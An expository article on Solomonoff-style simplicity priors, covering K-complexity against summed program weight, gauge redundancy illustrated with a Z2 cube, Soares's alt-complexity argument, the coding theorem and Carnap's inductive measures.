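# Simplicity priors over world models with redundant descriptive structure

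## What are a simplicity prior and a redundant description?

A simplicity prior is a rule that assigns higher starting probabilities to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. It is a numerical version of Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Computer scientists and philosophers of science use these priors to work out how an ideal learner with unlimited computing power would draw conclusions from evidence.

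A good theory often has many equivalent descriptions, each of which may specify some arbitrary choice. For example, a map-maker can measure longitude from Greenwich or Paris without changing the coastline. Physicists make a similar choice, called choosing a gauge, in their fundamental theories. Because a simplicity prior depends on descriptions, the extra length needed to specify the choice might lower a theory's probability, the number of descriptions might raise it, or the two effects might cancel. Which of these happens affects what a learner with this prior comes to believe about the world.

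### Programs as hypotheses

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, so one has to choose a language first. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* to base prior probabilities on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print the data. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program that any other computer can run. A hypothesis is then a program, and its predictions are whatever it prints. A program for the solar system might contain a law of gravitation, the planets' starting positions, and a loop that prints their positions each night as a string of bits.

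A program of L bits has weight 2<sup>−L</sup>, so each additional bit halves the weight. This weight is the probability that L fair coin tosses produce that program.

Weights can serve as probabilities only if they add up to no more than 1. If every string of bits counted as a program, the sum would be infinite, because there are two strings of one bit, four of two bits and so on, and the strings of each length would contribute a total of 1. A prefix-free code, in which no valid program is the beginning of another, prevents this. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) give a small example in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, encoding the numbers 1 to 4 as 0, 10, 110 and 111. The string 0111100 splits in only one way, into 0, 111, 10 and 0, which decodes to 1, 4, 2, 1. The four codewords have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which sum to 1. A theorem called the Kraft inequality guarantees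 that the sum never exceeds 1 for any prefix-free code.

The K-complexity of an object x (K is for the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. If U is the universal machine and |p| the length of program p,

$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}.$$

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares a thousand 9s in a row with a random number of a thousand digits. A one-line loop prints the 9s, while the shortest program for the random number has to contain more or less the whole number. Most strings are like the random number. Among all strings of a given length, at most one in 1,024 has a program that is ten or more bits shorter than the string. No algorithm can compute K-complexity in general, so it serves as a standard for reasoning about learners rather than a method for building them.

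K-complexity takes account of one program per object. The universal prior takes account of all of them. It gives x the weight

$$m(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-|p|},$$

which is the definition in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), among many other places. The name is not settled: Rathmanner and Hutter use "universal prior" for 2<sup>−K(x)</sup>, the weight of the shortest program alone. In the sum, four programs of 12 bits weigh as much as one program of 10 bits. An outcome might therefore have high probability because it has many long descriptions, as *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) remarks. Redundant descriptions get their interest from this possibility, and researchers disagree about how much it matters for a theory with arbitrary conventions.

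Learning from evidence is standard Bayesian updating. The learner multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For a deterministic program that probability is 1 or 0, so programs whose output doesn't match the data are eliminated and the rest keep their relative weights. Suppose the data so far are 0101 and only two programs with non-negligible weight fit them, one of 10 bits that repeats 01 forever and one of 13 bits that prints 0101 and then only 1s. The shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer, so the learner expects the next bit to be 0 with probability 8/9, and seeing a 0 would eliminate the longer program.

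The learner's error at each step is one minus the probability it gave to the bit that actually came. Rathmanner and Hutter report that if some program generates the whole sequence of observations, these errors, added up over the entire future, total no more than the K-complexity of the sequence times the natural logarithm of 2. For a world with a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most about 693. Because the total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero, so the learner ends up predicting almost perfectly.

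All of this depends on the choice of universal machine, and the invariance theorem limits how much. It states that for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c, the same for every object x, such that

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c.$$

Grünwald and Vitányi explain the theorem with two programming languages. A compiler written in LISP can translate Java programs into LISP. Any object with a Java program then has a LISP program that is longer by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the compiler and not on the object. A compiler in the other direction gives the reverse bound. Many date the birth of the field to the proof of this theorem in the 1960s, according to the survey *Algorithmic Information Theory*.

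The theorem puts no limit on the size of c. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that for any string, some universal machine gives it a K-complexity of 1, because the designer can build the string into the hardware. They answer that such a machine is unnatural and that compilers between natural machines are short, but admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural". Changing the machine can shift the difference in length between two hypotheses by up to 2c. If the compilers are short, a lead of a thousand bits is therefore safe, but a lead of five bits may only reflect the choice of machine.

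### Descriptions that differ only in convention

Gauge-like redundancy means that several descriptions differ only in convention and agree on everything observable. The simplest case is the choice of origin for coordinates. Suppose three beads sit on a long wire, and one person records their positions in centimetres as 2, 5 and 9. Another person starts the ruler a metre further to the left and records 102, 105 and 109. If only the arrangement of the beads matters, the two records describe the same thing.

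The orbit of a description is the set of all descriptions that the redundancy makes equivalent to it. For the beads, it contains every list made by adding the same number to all three positions. An invariant quantity has the same value in every description in an orbit. The gaps of 3 and 4 centimetres are invariant, but the position of the first bead is not. One way to remove the redundancy is gauge fixing, which uses a rule to choose one description from each orbit. For instance, putting the origin at the leftmost bead gives 0, 3 and 7. The other way is to use a reduced description, which states only invariant quantities, here the gaps 3 and 4.

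Electromagnetism has a larger freedom of the same kind. Physicists usually derive the electric field **E** and the magnetic field **B** from two potentials, a number V (the voltage) and a vector **A** at each point of space and time:

$$\mathbf{E} = -\nabla V - \frac{\partial \mathbf{A}}{\partial t}, \qquad \mathbf{B} = \nabla \times \mathbf{A}.$$

Adding 100 volts everywhere changes nothing, since the electric field depends only on how the voltage varies from place to place. More generally, we can pick any smooth function θ of space and time and replace V by V − ∂θ/∂t and **A** by **A** + ∇θ. The two changes cancel in **E**, and **B** stays the same because the curl of a gradient is zero. The choice of θ involves an arbitrary number at every point of spacetime, rather than the single number involved in shifting the origin for the beads. Gomes (2021), in *Why gauge?*, summarizes the idea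 of gauge as the use of a "descriptively redundant language" for nature and tries to explain why such a language should be fruitful.

Physicists mostly handle the freedom by gauge fixing. One common rule, the Coulomb gauge, requires the divergence of **A** to be zero. Wallace (2024) shows in *Gauge Invariance through Gauge Fixing* that, with suitable conditions at infinity, exactly one member of each orbit satisfies this rule. Other rules suit other calculations, and he compares choosing among them to choosing a coordinate system.

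A description that uses only invariant quantities can still be incomplete. Wallace calls a description complete if it gives two configurations the same value only when they are equivalent. The electric and magnetic fields can be incomplete in this sense once the theory includes charged quantum particles. Outside an idealised solenoid, a coil that confines its magnetic field to its interior, both fields are zero. Yet in the Aharonov–Bohm effect, two beams of charged particles that pass on either side of the solenoid interfere with a phase shift that depends on the magnetic flux inside it. The shift is proportional to the sum of **A** along a closed loop around the solenoid, which is invariant even though **A** at any single point is not. A reduced description of electromagnetism therefore needs facts about whole loops as well as points.

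Not every symmetry is a redundancy, as Earman argues in *Evaluating the Symmetry to Reality Inference*. He finds good reason to treat symmetry-related descriptions as describing the same reality in the cases physicists would class as gauge, but he resists extending this to symmetries in general.

### The cube

A cube with a 0 or 1 on each edge has the same structure and is small enough that everything can be counted. It has 8 corners and 12 edges. Flipping a corner means flipping the bits on the three edges that meet there. The only observable facts are the face parities. The parity of a face is the XOR of its four edge bits, which is 1 (odd) if an odd number of them are 1s and 0 (even) otherwise.

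Flipping a corner doesn't change the parity of any face, because each face that touches the corner contains exactly two of the three flipped edges and the other faces contain none. Corner flips are therefore changes of convention, and the parity of a face corresponds to the sum of **A** around a loop. Physicists study large grids of this kind in Z<sub>2</sub> lattice gauge theory. Hategan (2017), in *Entanglement Entropy in Pure $Z_2$ Gauge Lattices*, counts the states of a single square. The 16 settings of its four edges fall into two orbits of 8, so there are only two distinguishable states, odd and even.

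The cube's twelve bits have 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 settings. Its eight corners allow 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 combinations of flips, but flipping all eight corners flips every edge twice and changes nothing, as *Lattice Gauge Theories and Spin Models* (2016) notes for lattices in general. The 256 combinations therefore form pairs with the same effect, which leaves 128 distinct changes. Each orbit contains 128 settings, so there are 4,096 / 128 = 32 states.

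| | One square | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Edge bits | 4 | 12 |
| Edge settings | 16 | 4,096 |
| Settings in each orbit | 8 | 128 |
| Distinguishable states | 2 | 32 |
| Bits that fix the state | 1 | 5 |
| Bits of convention | 3 | 7 |

Any five of the cube's six face parities determine the sixth, so there are 32 possible states rather than 64. Each edge lies on two faces, so its bit appears twice in the XOR of all six parities and cancels. The XOR is therefore always 0, which means the number of odd faces is even. There is one way to have no odd faces, 15 ways to have two, 15 to have four and one to have six, for a total of 32. The same constraint appears in *Quantum spin liquids* (2023) for a small flat lattice that wraps around on itself so that each edge again borders two squares.

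One way to fix the gauge on the cube is to choose seven edges that connect all eight corners without closing a loop, and require their bits to be 0. Every orbit contains a setting that obeys this rule, because one can start at any corner, move outwards along these edges, and flip each new corner if its connecting edge is 1. The orbit contains only one such setting, because the seven edges all stay at 0 only if every corner is flipped or none is, and neither changes any edge. The other five edges then carry the five bits of the state.

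Each of those five edges closes a loop with some of the seven, whose bits are all 0, so its bit equals the parity of that loop. The parity of any loop is the XOR of the parities of the faces on one side of it, so the face parities determine the orbit. This also illustrates a point Wallace makes about electromagnetism, where critics complain that a gauge-fixed description mixes facts with conventions. An edge's bit is conventional on its own, but the value it has once the rule is in force is invariant.

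### Other things called redundancy

Idle structure is a part of a hypothesis that makes no difference to its predictions and is not a choice of convention. In a computer program, it may be code that never affects the output, which Lang calls "dead code" or a "comment" in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*. On the cube, it would be a thirteenth bit at the centre, attached to no face. Deleting this bit would require no change to the rest of the description. No edge bit is idle, since a 1 on any edge contributes to two face parities, and removing it would require changing other bits to preserve them.

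Rathmanner and Hutter consider the simplest kind of idle structure, arbitrary bits added to the end of a finished program. A 10-bit program can be extended to 15 bits in 32 ways. Each extension has weight 2<sup>−15</sup>, and the 32 together weigh 2<sup>−10</sup>, exactly as much as the original, so Rathmanner and Hutter count the original once and ignore the padded copies. Idle structure is not always so easy to distinguish from convention. A program's weight depends on its length, not on what its bits do, and an interpreter has to decide whether two versions of a program describe one world in two ways or two worlds that look alike.

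Repeated information, by contrast, is a feature of the world that one can recover from any of several parts of the world alone. If three people copy the cube's state into three notebooks, any one notebook is enough to learn it. We can observe that the notebooks agree, and they could have disagreed, whereas no observation could reveal which of the 128 settings in an orbit is the "real" one. Work on natural latents uses the word "redundancy" for repeated information. A natural latent is a hidden variable that makes the parts of the data independent of one another and that one can recover from any single part. The constraint on the six face parities is a third case, because no single face reveals the parity of another.

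### Ontologies

An ontology is the kinds of things and variables a model uses to describe the world. One model of the cube may use twelve edge bits and another five face parities, and the two predict the same observations. People's ontology includes patients, bridges and promises, while an AI that has learned to predict text or camera images may describe the same world in quite different terms. Somebody who wants the AI to keep a patient healthy, or wants to know whether it predicts that a bridge will hold, has to find what in its world model corresponds to "healthy" or "hold". Researchers call this problem ontology identification. A pointer is a rule or program that reads the value of a concept off the model's internal state. A pointer to "the top face is odd" must combine four bits in the edge model but may need only one in the parity model.

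## Does a simplicity prior penalise a theory for its arbitrary conventions?

A program that stores the cube's twelve edge bits includes seven bits of convention, which make it longer without affecting any face parity. Whether the extra length makes the theory less probable depends on whether the prior counts only the shortest program that outputs the data x, as K-complexity does, or every program that outputs x, as the universal prior m(x) does. The total-weight complexity of x is −log₂ m(x).

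If only one program produces x, the two measures are equal. Each additional program lowers the total-weight complexity, but it changes the K-complexity only if it is shorter than all the others.

### Soares's argument

Nate Soares (2022) argues in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* that total-weight complexity, which he calls alt-complexity, is the better measure of simplicity. He starts with a programmer who writes code to draw a three-dimensional scene and has to choose which point is the origin and which axis points up. These choices lengthen the code, but Soares doubts that they complicate it the way an extra loop or if-statement does, because any other choice would have made the program about as long.

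We can quantify this intuition by adding the programs' weights. Two programs of 17 bits have a combined weight of 2 × 2<sup>−17</sup> = 2<sup>−16</sup>, the same as one program of 16 bits, while the K-complexity stays at 17. Each doubling of the number of programs offsets one bit of length, so 256 programs offset eight bits.

K-complexity and total-weight complexity can rank hypotheses differently. Suppose the only programs that fit the data are one 4-bit program that predicts a 0 and three 5-bit programs that predict a 1. The first has weight 2/32 and the other three have 3/32 between them, so the learner gives a 1 probability 3/5, even though the shortest program predicts a 0. Soares uses this example against the common belief that Solomonoff's method favours the hypothesis with the lowest K-complexity. He also points out that total-weight complexity is a cross-entropy, the number of bits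 of surprise for a learner with the universal prior if the hypothesis turns out to be true.

Soares then looks to physics for evidence. A straightforward simulation of relativistic particles needs an origin, an orientation and a standard of rest. Electromagnetism also requires, roughly speaking, choosing a point on a circle for every point of spacetime. The laws work equally well whichever choices we make. Soares reasons that if Ockham's razor is right and the world is simple, we can learn something about what "simple" means from the world, and that our physics looks much simpler when we sum over conventions than when we count the complexity of specifying one.

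He considers the objection that a cleverer program could avoid the conventions, for instance by storing the particles' positions relative to each other. He replies that the program would still have to list the particles in some order. He adds that gauge theories seem to require an arbitrary choice, though he calls his grasp of gauge theory "tenuous".

Short programs can do more than this reply implies. K-complexity includes the bits needed to specify the simplest convention, which may be far fewer than a typical convention needs. An origin at a random point, specified to a thousand decimal places, takes more than 3,000 bits, but "put the origin at the first particle" takes only a few. A program can list particles on a line from left to right and store the gaps between them. The Coulomb gauge is a one-line rule. The shortest program therefore never needs more bits for its conventions than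 it takes to state the shortest rule that settles them and lets the program leave out the redundant data.

### The cube's programs

On the cube we can do the sum exactly. Suppose a law of a bits tells the machine to read twelve edge bits and print the six face parities. Any of the 4,096 edge settings completes the program, which then has a + 12 bits. The 128 settings in an orbit all lead to the same printed parities, so the combined weight of their programs is

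$$128 \times 2^{-(a+12)} = 2^{-(a+5)}.$$

The summed weight equals that of a single program with an equally long law that stores only five bits. Each bit of convention halves the weight of every program and doubles the number of programs, so the sum neither penalises nor rewards the conventions. The cancellation is the same for every state because all 32 orbits are the same size, but some other redundancies have orbits of different sizes. If these were the only programs, the K-complexity would be a + 12, and a learner who used 2<sup>−K</sup> as the prior weight would give the state 1/128 of the summed weight.

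This cancellation requires the program to print only the parities. If it printed the edge bits too, the 128 programs would have 128 different outputs, and no two of them would contribute to the same output's probability. The universal prior therefore cancels the penalty for arbitrary conventions when it is assigned to records of observations, but not when it is assigned to complete descriptions of a model's internal state.

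Soares mentions in a footnote that K-complexity performs better if programs may use random numbers, and the cube shows why. A program that tosses a coin for each edge is short because it doesn't specify any particular setting. If it is a bits long, it prints a given set of parities with probability 128/4,096 = 1/32, so it contributes 2<sup>−a</sup> × 1/32 to that output, which is again 2<sup>−(a+5)</sup>.

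### The coding theorem

The cube has a gap of seven bits, which might suggest that a theory with a million bits of convention would have a gap of a million. The coding theorem, which Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic probability* credits to Leonid Levin (1974), rules this out. For programs that halt with a finite output, there is a constant c such that, for every output x,

$$-\log_2 m(x) \le K(x) \le -\log_2 m(x) + c.$$

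The first inequality holds because the shortest program is one of the terms in the sum. The second is surprising because it means that an output with a great many long programs must also have a short one. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (Banerjee, 2026) gives the key step, which is that if k programs of length n produce x, then some program of length n − log<sub>2</sub> k + O(1) also produces it, where O(1) stands for a fixed number of bits. The cube has k = 128 and n = a + 12, so it must have a program of a + 5 bits plus a constant.

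The proof constructs this program. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Algorithmic Randomness* (Shen, Uspensky and Vereshchagin, 2017) gives the construction in detail, and a slightly simplified version has four steps.

1. Run all programs in parallel. Start with one step of the first program, then run a step of each of the first two, then of the first three, and so on, so that a program that never halts cannot hold up the others.
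2. Keep a running total for each output. When a program of length L halts and prints x, add 2<sup>−L</sup> to the total for x. The totals never fall, and the total for x approaches m(x) from below.
3. Whenever the total for x reaches a new power of one half, 2<sup>−k</sup>, give x a new codeword of k + 1 bits.
4. To decode a codeword, repeat the first three steps until they assign that codeword to some output, and print the output.

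Step 3 never runs out of codewords. The codewords for x all have different lengths, so their weights add up to less than twice the largest weight, and that bound is at most m(x). The weights of all codewords for all outputs therefore add up to no more than 1. By the Kraft–Chaitin lemma, a constructive version of the Kraft inequality, we can then choose the codewords one at a time, without knowing the later requests, so that none is the beginning of another.

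Shen and colleagues compare this to a computer's memory manager that must give each process an unbroken block of memory and can never take a block back. If the manager issued a new block after every tiny increase in demand, it would run out of memory. If it issues a new block only when demand has doubled, the waste stays within a fixed proportion.

The shortest codeword for x is at most two bits longer than −log<sub>2</sub> m(x). A complete program for x consists of the decoder followed by this codeword. The decoder is the same for every x, so c is the decoder's length plus two.

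Suppose the cube's law has 20 bits. Then each of the 128 programs for a state has 32 bits, and their total-weight complexity is 25 bits. If no other program for the same output adds to the running total, it reaches 2<sup>−32</sup> when the first of the 128 halts, 2<sup>−31</sup> after two, 2<sup>−30</sup> after four, and 2<sup>−25</sup> after all of them. The state receives codewords of 33, 32, 31 and so on down to 26 bits. The last is only one bit above the total-weight complexity, and no part of it records an edge setting. The resulting program runs every program, sorts them by what they print, and prints the output with that codeword.

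A program made for the cube can be shorter than this general one. It can keep the 20-bit law, apply it to all 4,096 settings, group them by their face parities, and use a five-bit number to choose one of the 32 groups. Soares imagines a similar short program for physics that goes through all gauges and performs some kind of check. Alternatively, the cube program can fix the gauge by setting seven connecting edges to 0 and reading the other five from its input. Either method uses code to replace the seven bits that specify the convention.

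For a single cube that code probably takes more than seven bits, so the plain program with twelve edge bits may be the shortest after all. The balance changes for larger grids. A cubic grid with 100 corners along each side has 1,000,000 corners and 2,970,000 edges, and by the same count as before, 999,999 of the edge bits are convention. To fix the gauge, a program can set three groups of edges to 0:

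- all edges that run from left to right;
- the edges on the left face that run from front to back;
- the vertical edges on the line where the left and front faces meet.

These edges connect all the corners without closing a loop, and there are 999,999 of them. The code for this rule is the same length for a grid with 200 corners along each side, except for the bits that specify the grid's size, which the law needs anyway. As the grid grows, the number of conventions increases without limit, but the difference between K-complexity and total-weight complexity stays below the combined length of the rule and the few lines that apply it.

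### How much evidence physics provides

Commenters on Soares's post pointed out that the coding theorem is a textbook result. Since the two measures differ by at most a constant, they said, physics can provide only a bounded amount of evidence for one over the other. Soares replied in an addition to the post that even if the constant is only 10 bits, a large cluster of long programs could have 1,024 times as much weight as the best single program. One short program would hold 99% of the weight in some possible worlds and about a thousandth in others. He thinks our world looks more like the latter, with the cluster outweighing the best single program by a factor of "perhaps 512".

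Soares is right that a bound on the difference doesn't make the difference zero. His figure of 10 bits may also be too low, because the general decoder has to run every program and manage the codewords. If the decoder took 400 bits, the theorem alone would allow a factor of about 10<sup>120</sup>.

But he offers 512 only as an illustration. To support it, someone would have to choose a universal machine, find the shortest program for our physics, and show that it is nine bits longer than the total-weight complexity. Gauge theories are not an obvious place to look for a large gap, because physicists have short rules for fixing the gauge. A nine-bit difference is also small enough to depend on the choice of machine. If the machine has a built-in instruction that groups equivalent settings, the shortest program can use it and most of the gap disappears.

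The accounting part of the argument still holds. A learner with the universal prior doesn't give a theory less weight because its natural formulation contains arbitrary choices. A learner who uses 2<sup>−K</sup> may do so, but by at most a fixed factor, however many choices the theory contains. The evidence from physics is much weaker than Soares first suggested, and he accepted part of the correction. He had conjectured that many theorems of algorithmic information theory are awkward because they use K-complexity, but after the exchange he doubted that this explained as much as he had thought.

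### Sequences that never end

The coding theorem applies to programs that print something and halt. A learner that predicts the world sees a sequence with no definite end, and at each moment it needs the probability that the sequence begins with the bits seen so far. Theorists therefore use monotone machines, which read their input from left to right and cannot erase a bit they have written. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* defines the algorithmic probability M(x) as the probability that such a machine's output begins with x when coin tosses supply its input. The monotone complexity Km(x) is the length of the shortest input that makes the output begin with x.

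Levin conjectured that Km(x) and −log<sub>2</sub> M(x) also differ by at most a constant. Gacs (1983) disproved this in *On the relation between descriptional complexity and algorithmic probability*. *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability* (Day, 2009) summarises the result as showing that, for infinitely many finite strings, the difference is greater than a version of the inverse Ackermann function of the string's length. This function grows without limit, but so slowly that it stays in single digits for any length that could occur in practice. Day improved the lower bound to a function of the order of log log n, where n is the length. This also grows slowly. With base-2 logarithms, log log n passes 10 only when n exceeds 2<sup>1024</sup>.

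There is also an upper bound, which Schmidhuber (2000), in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, states. If L(x) is −log<sub>2</sub> M(x) rounded to a whole number, then

$$L(x) - 1 \le Km(x) \le L(x) + Km(L(x)) + O(1).$$

The extra term is the description length of the number L(x), which is at most slightly more than the logarithm of L(x). The largest possible gap lies somewhere between the two bounds.

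The proof of the coding theorem fails because beginnings of sequences overlap. The string 01 is the beginning of both 010 and 011, so any program for either longer string is also a program for 01, and the block of codewords for 010 has to lie inside the block for 01. Shen and colleagues describe this difficulty as a game between a client, who keeps requesting more space for different strings, and a server, who has to allocate unbroken blocks. The server can leave free space next to a block in case the request grows, but the client may never use it. If the server gives that space to another string and the request then grows, the server has to find a new, larger block. When strings branch into longer strings, the waste accumulates from level to level, and the client can force it above any fixed factor.

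The consequences for a theory with arbitrary conventions are milder than this suggests. Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates the learner's whole sequence of observations. L(x) then can't exceed about 1,000, however long the sequence runs, and describing a number of that size takes ten bits plus a few more to mark where it ends. Schmidhuber's upper bound therefore limits the gap for this world to that amount plus a constant. The gap can grow without limit only across strings of ever greater complexity.

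Even then, the conventions of a single law don't produce such a gap. Shen and colleagues prove that for any computable probability distribution μ over infinite sequences, there is a constant c such that Km(x) ≤ −log<sub>2</sub> μ(x) + c for every x. The proof works because μ gives the probability of every continuation in advance, so the server can calculate how much space each one will need.

Suppose a law takes *a* bits to specify and produces observations forever, and coin tosses decide its starting conditions and all its conventions. The resulting distribution over observations, μ, is computable. The programs for this law contribute 2<sup>−a</sup>μ(x) to M(x), and by the theorem there is a single program whose length is within a fixed number of bits of the negative base-2 logarithm of that total. The gap that Gacs discovered comes from the mixture of all possible programs, whose totals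 rise unpredictably, and not from the gauge freedom of any one such theory.

### When equivalent programs are hard to identify

An alternative to adding up the weights of equivalent programs is to merge the programs first and then assign weight to each group. This is easy on the cube, where two edge settings are equivalent exactly when they have the same six face parities, but it is impossible in general. Suppose program A prints 0s forever. Program B also prints 0s while it simulates a third program, but prints a 1 if that program ever halts. A and B are equivalent if and only if the third program runs forever, and no algorithm can determine this for every program. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes.

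Summation avoids the problem because it never needs to know whether two programs will always agree. A and B both add weight to every string of 0s that they print. If B prints a 1 at the millionth step, its weight from then on goes to a different string, and the learner's next observation eliminates one of the two programs. At each stage we only have to compare finite outputs. (The full sum is still not computable, but step 2 of the proof shows how to approach it from below.)

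The difficulty returns if we ask about the complexity of a hypothesis instead of an output. Soares defines his measure for functions such as sorting a list, which bubblesort and quicksort compute in different ways. Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, argues that the commenters were probably wrong to apply the coding theorem to functions. When a program prints a string and halts, step 2 adds the program's weight to the total for that string. To do the same for functions, we would need to know which function a program computes, and that depends on its behaviour on infinitely many inputs. Lang knows of no proof that avoids this problem, and he thinks the theorem probably fails for functions.

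The constant bound therefore holds for finite records of observations, but may not hold for hypotheses in general. A theory with an explicit gauge-fixing rule doesn't depend on the general theorem, because the rule provides the short program.

Banerjee's theorem encounters a similar obstacle in a different setting. Banerjee defines a symmetry as a computable rule that rearranges the set of all binary strings, and describes a string x by giving a symmetry that leaves x in place and moves every other string. For x = 01, one such symmetry exchanges 00 with the empty string and flips the last bit of every string other than 00, 01 and the empty one. To recover x from the symmetry, one tries strings in turn until one of them stays where it is. The symmetry prior m<sub>G</sub>(x) is the summed weight of all programs for symmetries of this kind within a chosen group G. Banerjee proves that

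$$-\log_2 m_G(x) = K(x) + O(1)$$

if there is a computable procedure that finds, for every string, a symmetry in G that fixes only that string. The group of all computable symmetries satisfies this condition. Banerjee credits the central fact to Trejo, Kreinovich and Longpré, who proved a version for shortest descriptions in 2000. For groups without such a procedure the question is open, because no general test can confirm that a symmetry has no second fixed point.

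The theorem connects symmetry with a simplicity prior, but it is not about gauge-like redundancy. A gauge symmetry moves one description to another that represents the same state, whereas Banerjee's symmetries single out one string by moving all the others, which have nothing in common with it. One of the paper's open problems is closer to the cube. The task is to describe a string by a group and the orbit that contains it, treating the string's position within the orbit as noise.

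Lang also shows that summing over programs can make the weights of hypotheses depend more on the choice of universal machine than their predictions do. If a hypothesis's weight is the chance that random code encodes it, changing the machine can alter the weight by more than any constant factor. The usual prior based on K-complexity, which assigns weights to positions in a numbered list of hypotheses, changes by at most a constant factor. Yet the two priors give observations the same probabilities, up to a constant factor.

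Lang illustrates the difference with three hypotheses, the third of which is an equal mixture of the first two. One learner gives each a prior probability of 1/3, and another gives 1/2 to each of the first two and nothing to the mixture. The two learners make identical predictions for all possible data, but they disagree about how probable each hypothesis is.

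## When does redundancy change which hypothesis is favoured?

The conventions on the cube cancel because two numbers match. Each state has 128 descriptions, and each description is seven bits longer than one that stores only the state. In general, suppose a hypothesis has a reduced description of r bits and N equivalent descriptions that are each b bits longer. The combined weight of the N descriptions is

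$$N \times 2^{-(r+b)} = 2^{-(r+b-\log_2 N)}.$$

The hypothesis gains log<sub>2</sub> N − b bits compared with the reduced description alone. For the cube this is 7 − 7 = 0. With 16 descriptions of the same length, the hypothesis would lose three bits, reducing its weight to an eighth.

A gain or loss affects the ranking only if it differs between hypotheses. If every hypothesis gains three bits, rescaling the weights to sum to 1 removes the effect. We call the difference between two hypotheses' gains a tilt.

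A prior that keeps only the shortest description sets N to 1, so each hypothesis is penalised for all of its b bits. Suppose theory A takes 20 bits and has no conventions, while theory B has a 15-bit law and 7 bits of convention, and so has 128 programs of 22 bits each. Adding up the weights of all the programs gives B a weight of 2<sup>−15</sup>, which is 32 times that of A, whereas keeping one program per theory gives B only 2<sup>−22</sup>, a quarter of the weight of A.

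This reversal depends on the language. If the language can express a gauge-fixing rule for B in g bits, B also has a program of 15 + g bits, so B beats A under either prior when g is less than 5. Some languages can't express such a rule, such as a file format that requires a value for every edge of a grid. In that format, the penalty for keeping one description is the full number of convention bits, which is 999,999 for the grid with 100 corners along each side.

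### Orbits of unequal size

Adding up the weights doesn't guarantee that the conventions cancel, because orbits can differ in size. The orbit-stabiliser relation tells us when they do. Let G be the group of all symmetries that turn a description into an equivalent one, and let the stabiliser of x be the set of symmetries that leave x unchanged. Then

$$|\text{orbit of } x| = \frac{|G|}{|\text{stabiliser of } x|}.$$

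Two symmetries turn x into the same description exactly when they differ by a member of the stabiliser of x, so every description in the orbit arises from the same number of symmetries. On the cube, every setting has the same stabiliser (flipping no corners or all of them), so all orbits are the same size.

Suppose four coins, labelled 1 to 4, each show heads or tails, and the labels are a matter of convention. There are 16 labelled descriptions and 24 ways to permute the labels. If all four coins show heads, every permutation leaves the description unchanged, so the orbit has one member. If two show heads, only the four permutations that swap heads with heads and tails with tails leave it unchanged, so the orbit has 24 / 4 = 6 members.

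| Number of heads | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations that change nothing | 24 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Labelled descriptions | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Class probability if all descriptions weigh the same | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |
| Class probability if all classes weigh the same | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Probability of each description in that case | 1/5 | 1/20 | 1/30 | 1/20 | 1/5 |

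A labelled description takes four bits, while a choice among five equally likely classes takes log<sub>2</sub> 5, or about 2.3 bits. So b is about 1.7 for every class, but log<sub>2</sub> N ranges from 0 to 2.6. The class with two heads therefore gains 0.9 bits, and the class with four heads loses 1.7. A prior that is uniform over descriptions favours the class with two heads over the class with four by a factor of six. A learner who keeps one labelled description per class assigns each class a probability of one fifth, since all the descriptions are equally long.

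Symmetric states have small orbits, so they get less weight when we add up descriptions of equal length. In a more flexible language they may also have short descriptions, which would increase their weight. Alamino (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Physical Theories*, states that a more symmetric object needs a shorter description, and links this to the size of its symmetry group. A row of 100 heads fits this claim, since it has only one labelled description and a very short program prints it. But objects with symmetry groups of the same size can have descriptions of very different lengths. For example, the same number of permutations leave a 100-coin row unchanged whether it alternates between heads and tails or is a jumble with 50 heads, but only the alternating row has a short program.

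### Carnap's two measures

In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the choice between the two class probabilities in the table when he tried to define how strongly evidence supports a prediction. He used a simple formal language with names for individuals and words for their properties. A state description specifies which properties each individual has. A structure description groups all state descriptions that differ only by swapping individuals. For the four coins, the 16 labelled rows are state descriptions and the five classes are structure descriptions.

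One of his measures, which we can call the state measure, gives every state description the same weight. The other, the structure measure, gives every structure description the same weight and divides that weight equally among its state descriptions.

Suppose the first three coins have come up heads. The only rows still possible are HHHH and HHHT. Under the state measure each has probability 1/16, so the probability that the fourth coin shows heads is 1/2. Under the structure measure HHHH has probability 1/5 and HHHT has 1/20, so the probability of heads is

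$$\frac{1/5}{1/5 + 1/20} = \frac{4}{5}.$$

More evidence doesn't help a learner who uses the state measure. Carnap considers 101 individuals, 100 of which have been examined for a property. The state measure gives the last one a probability of 1/2 of having the property, whether 100, 50 or none of the others had it. If all 100 had it, the structure measure gives 101/102. Carnap concludes that adopting the state measure would mean never letting experience influence expectations, and rejects it as "entirely inadequate".

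Under the state measure, the coins are fair and independent, so one coin gives no information about another. The structure measure gives the same probabilities as assuming that all the coins share an unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Under this assumption, three heads are evidence of a bias towards heads. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, identifies the resulting rule as Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(t + 2) after h heads in t tosses.

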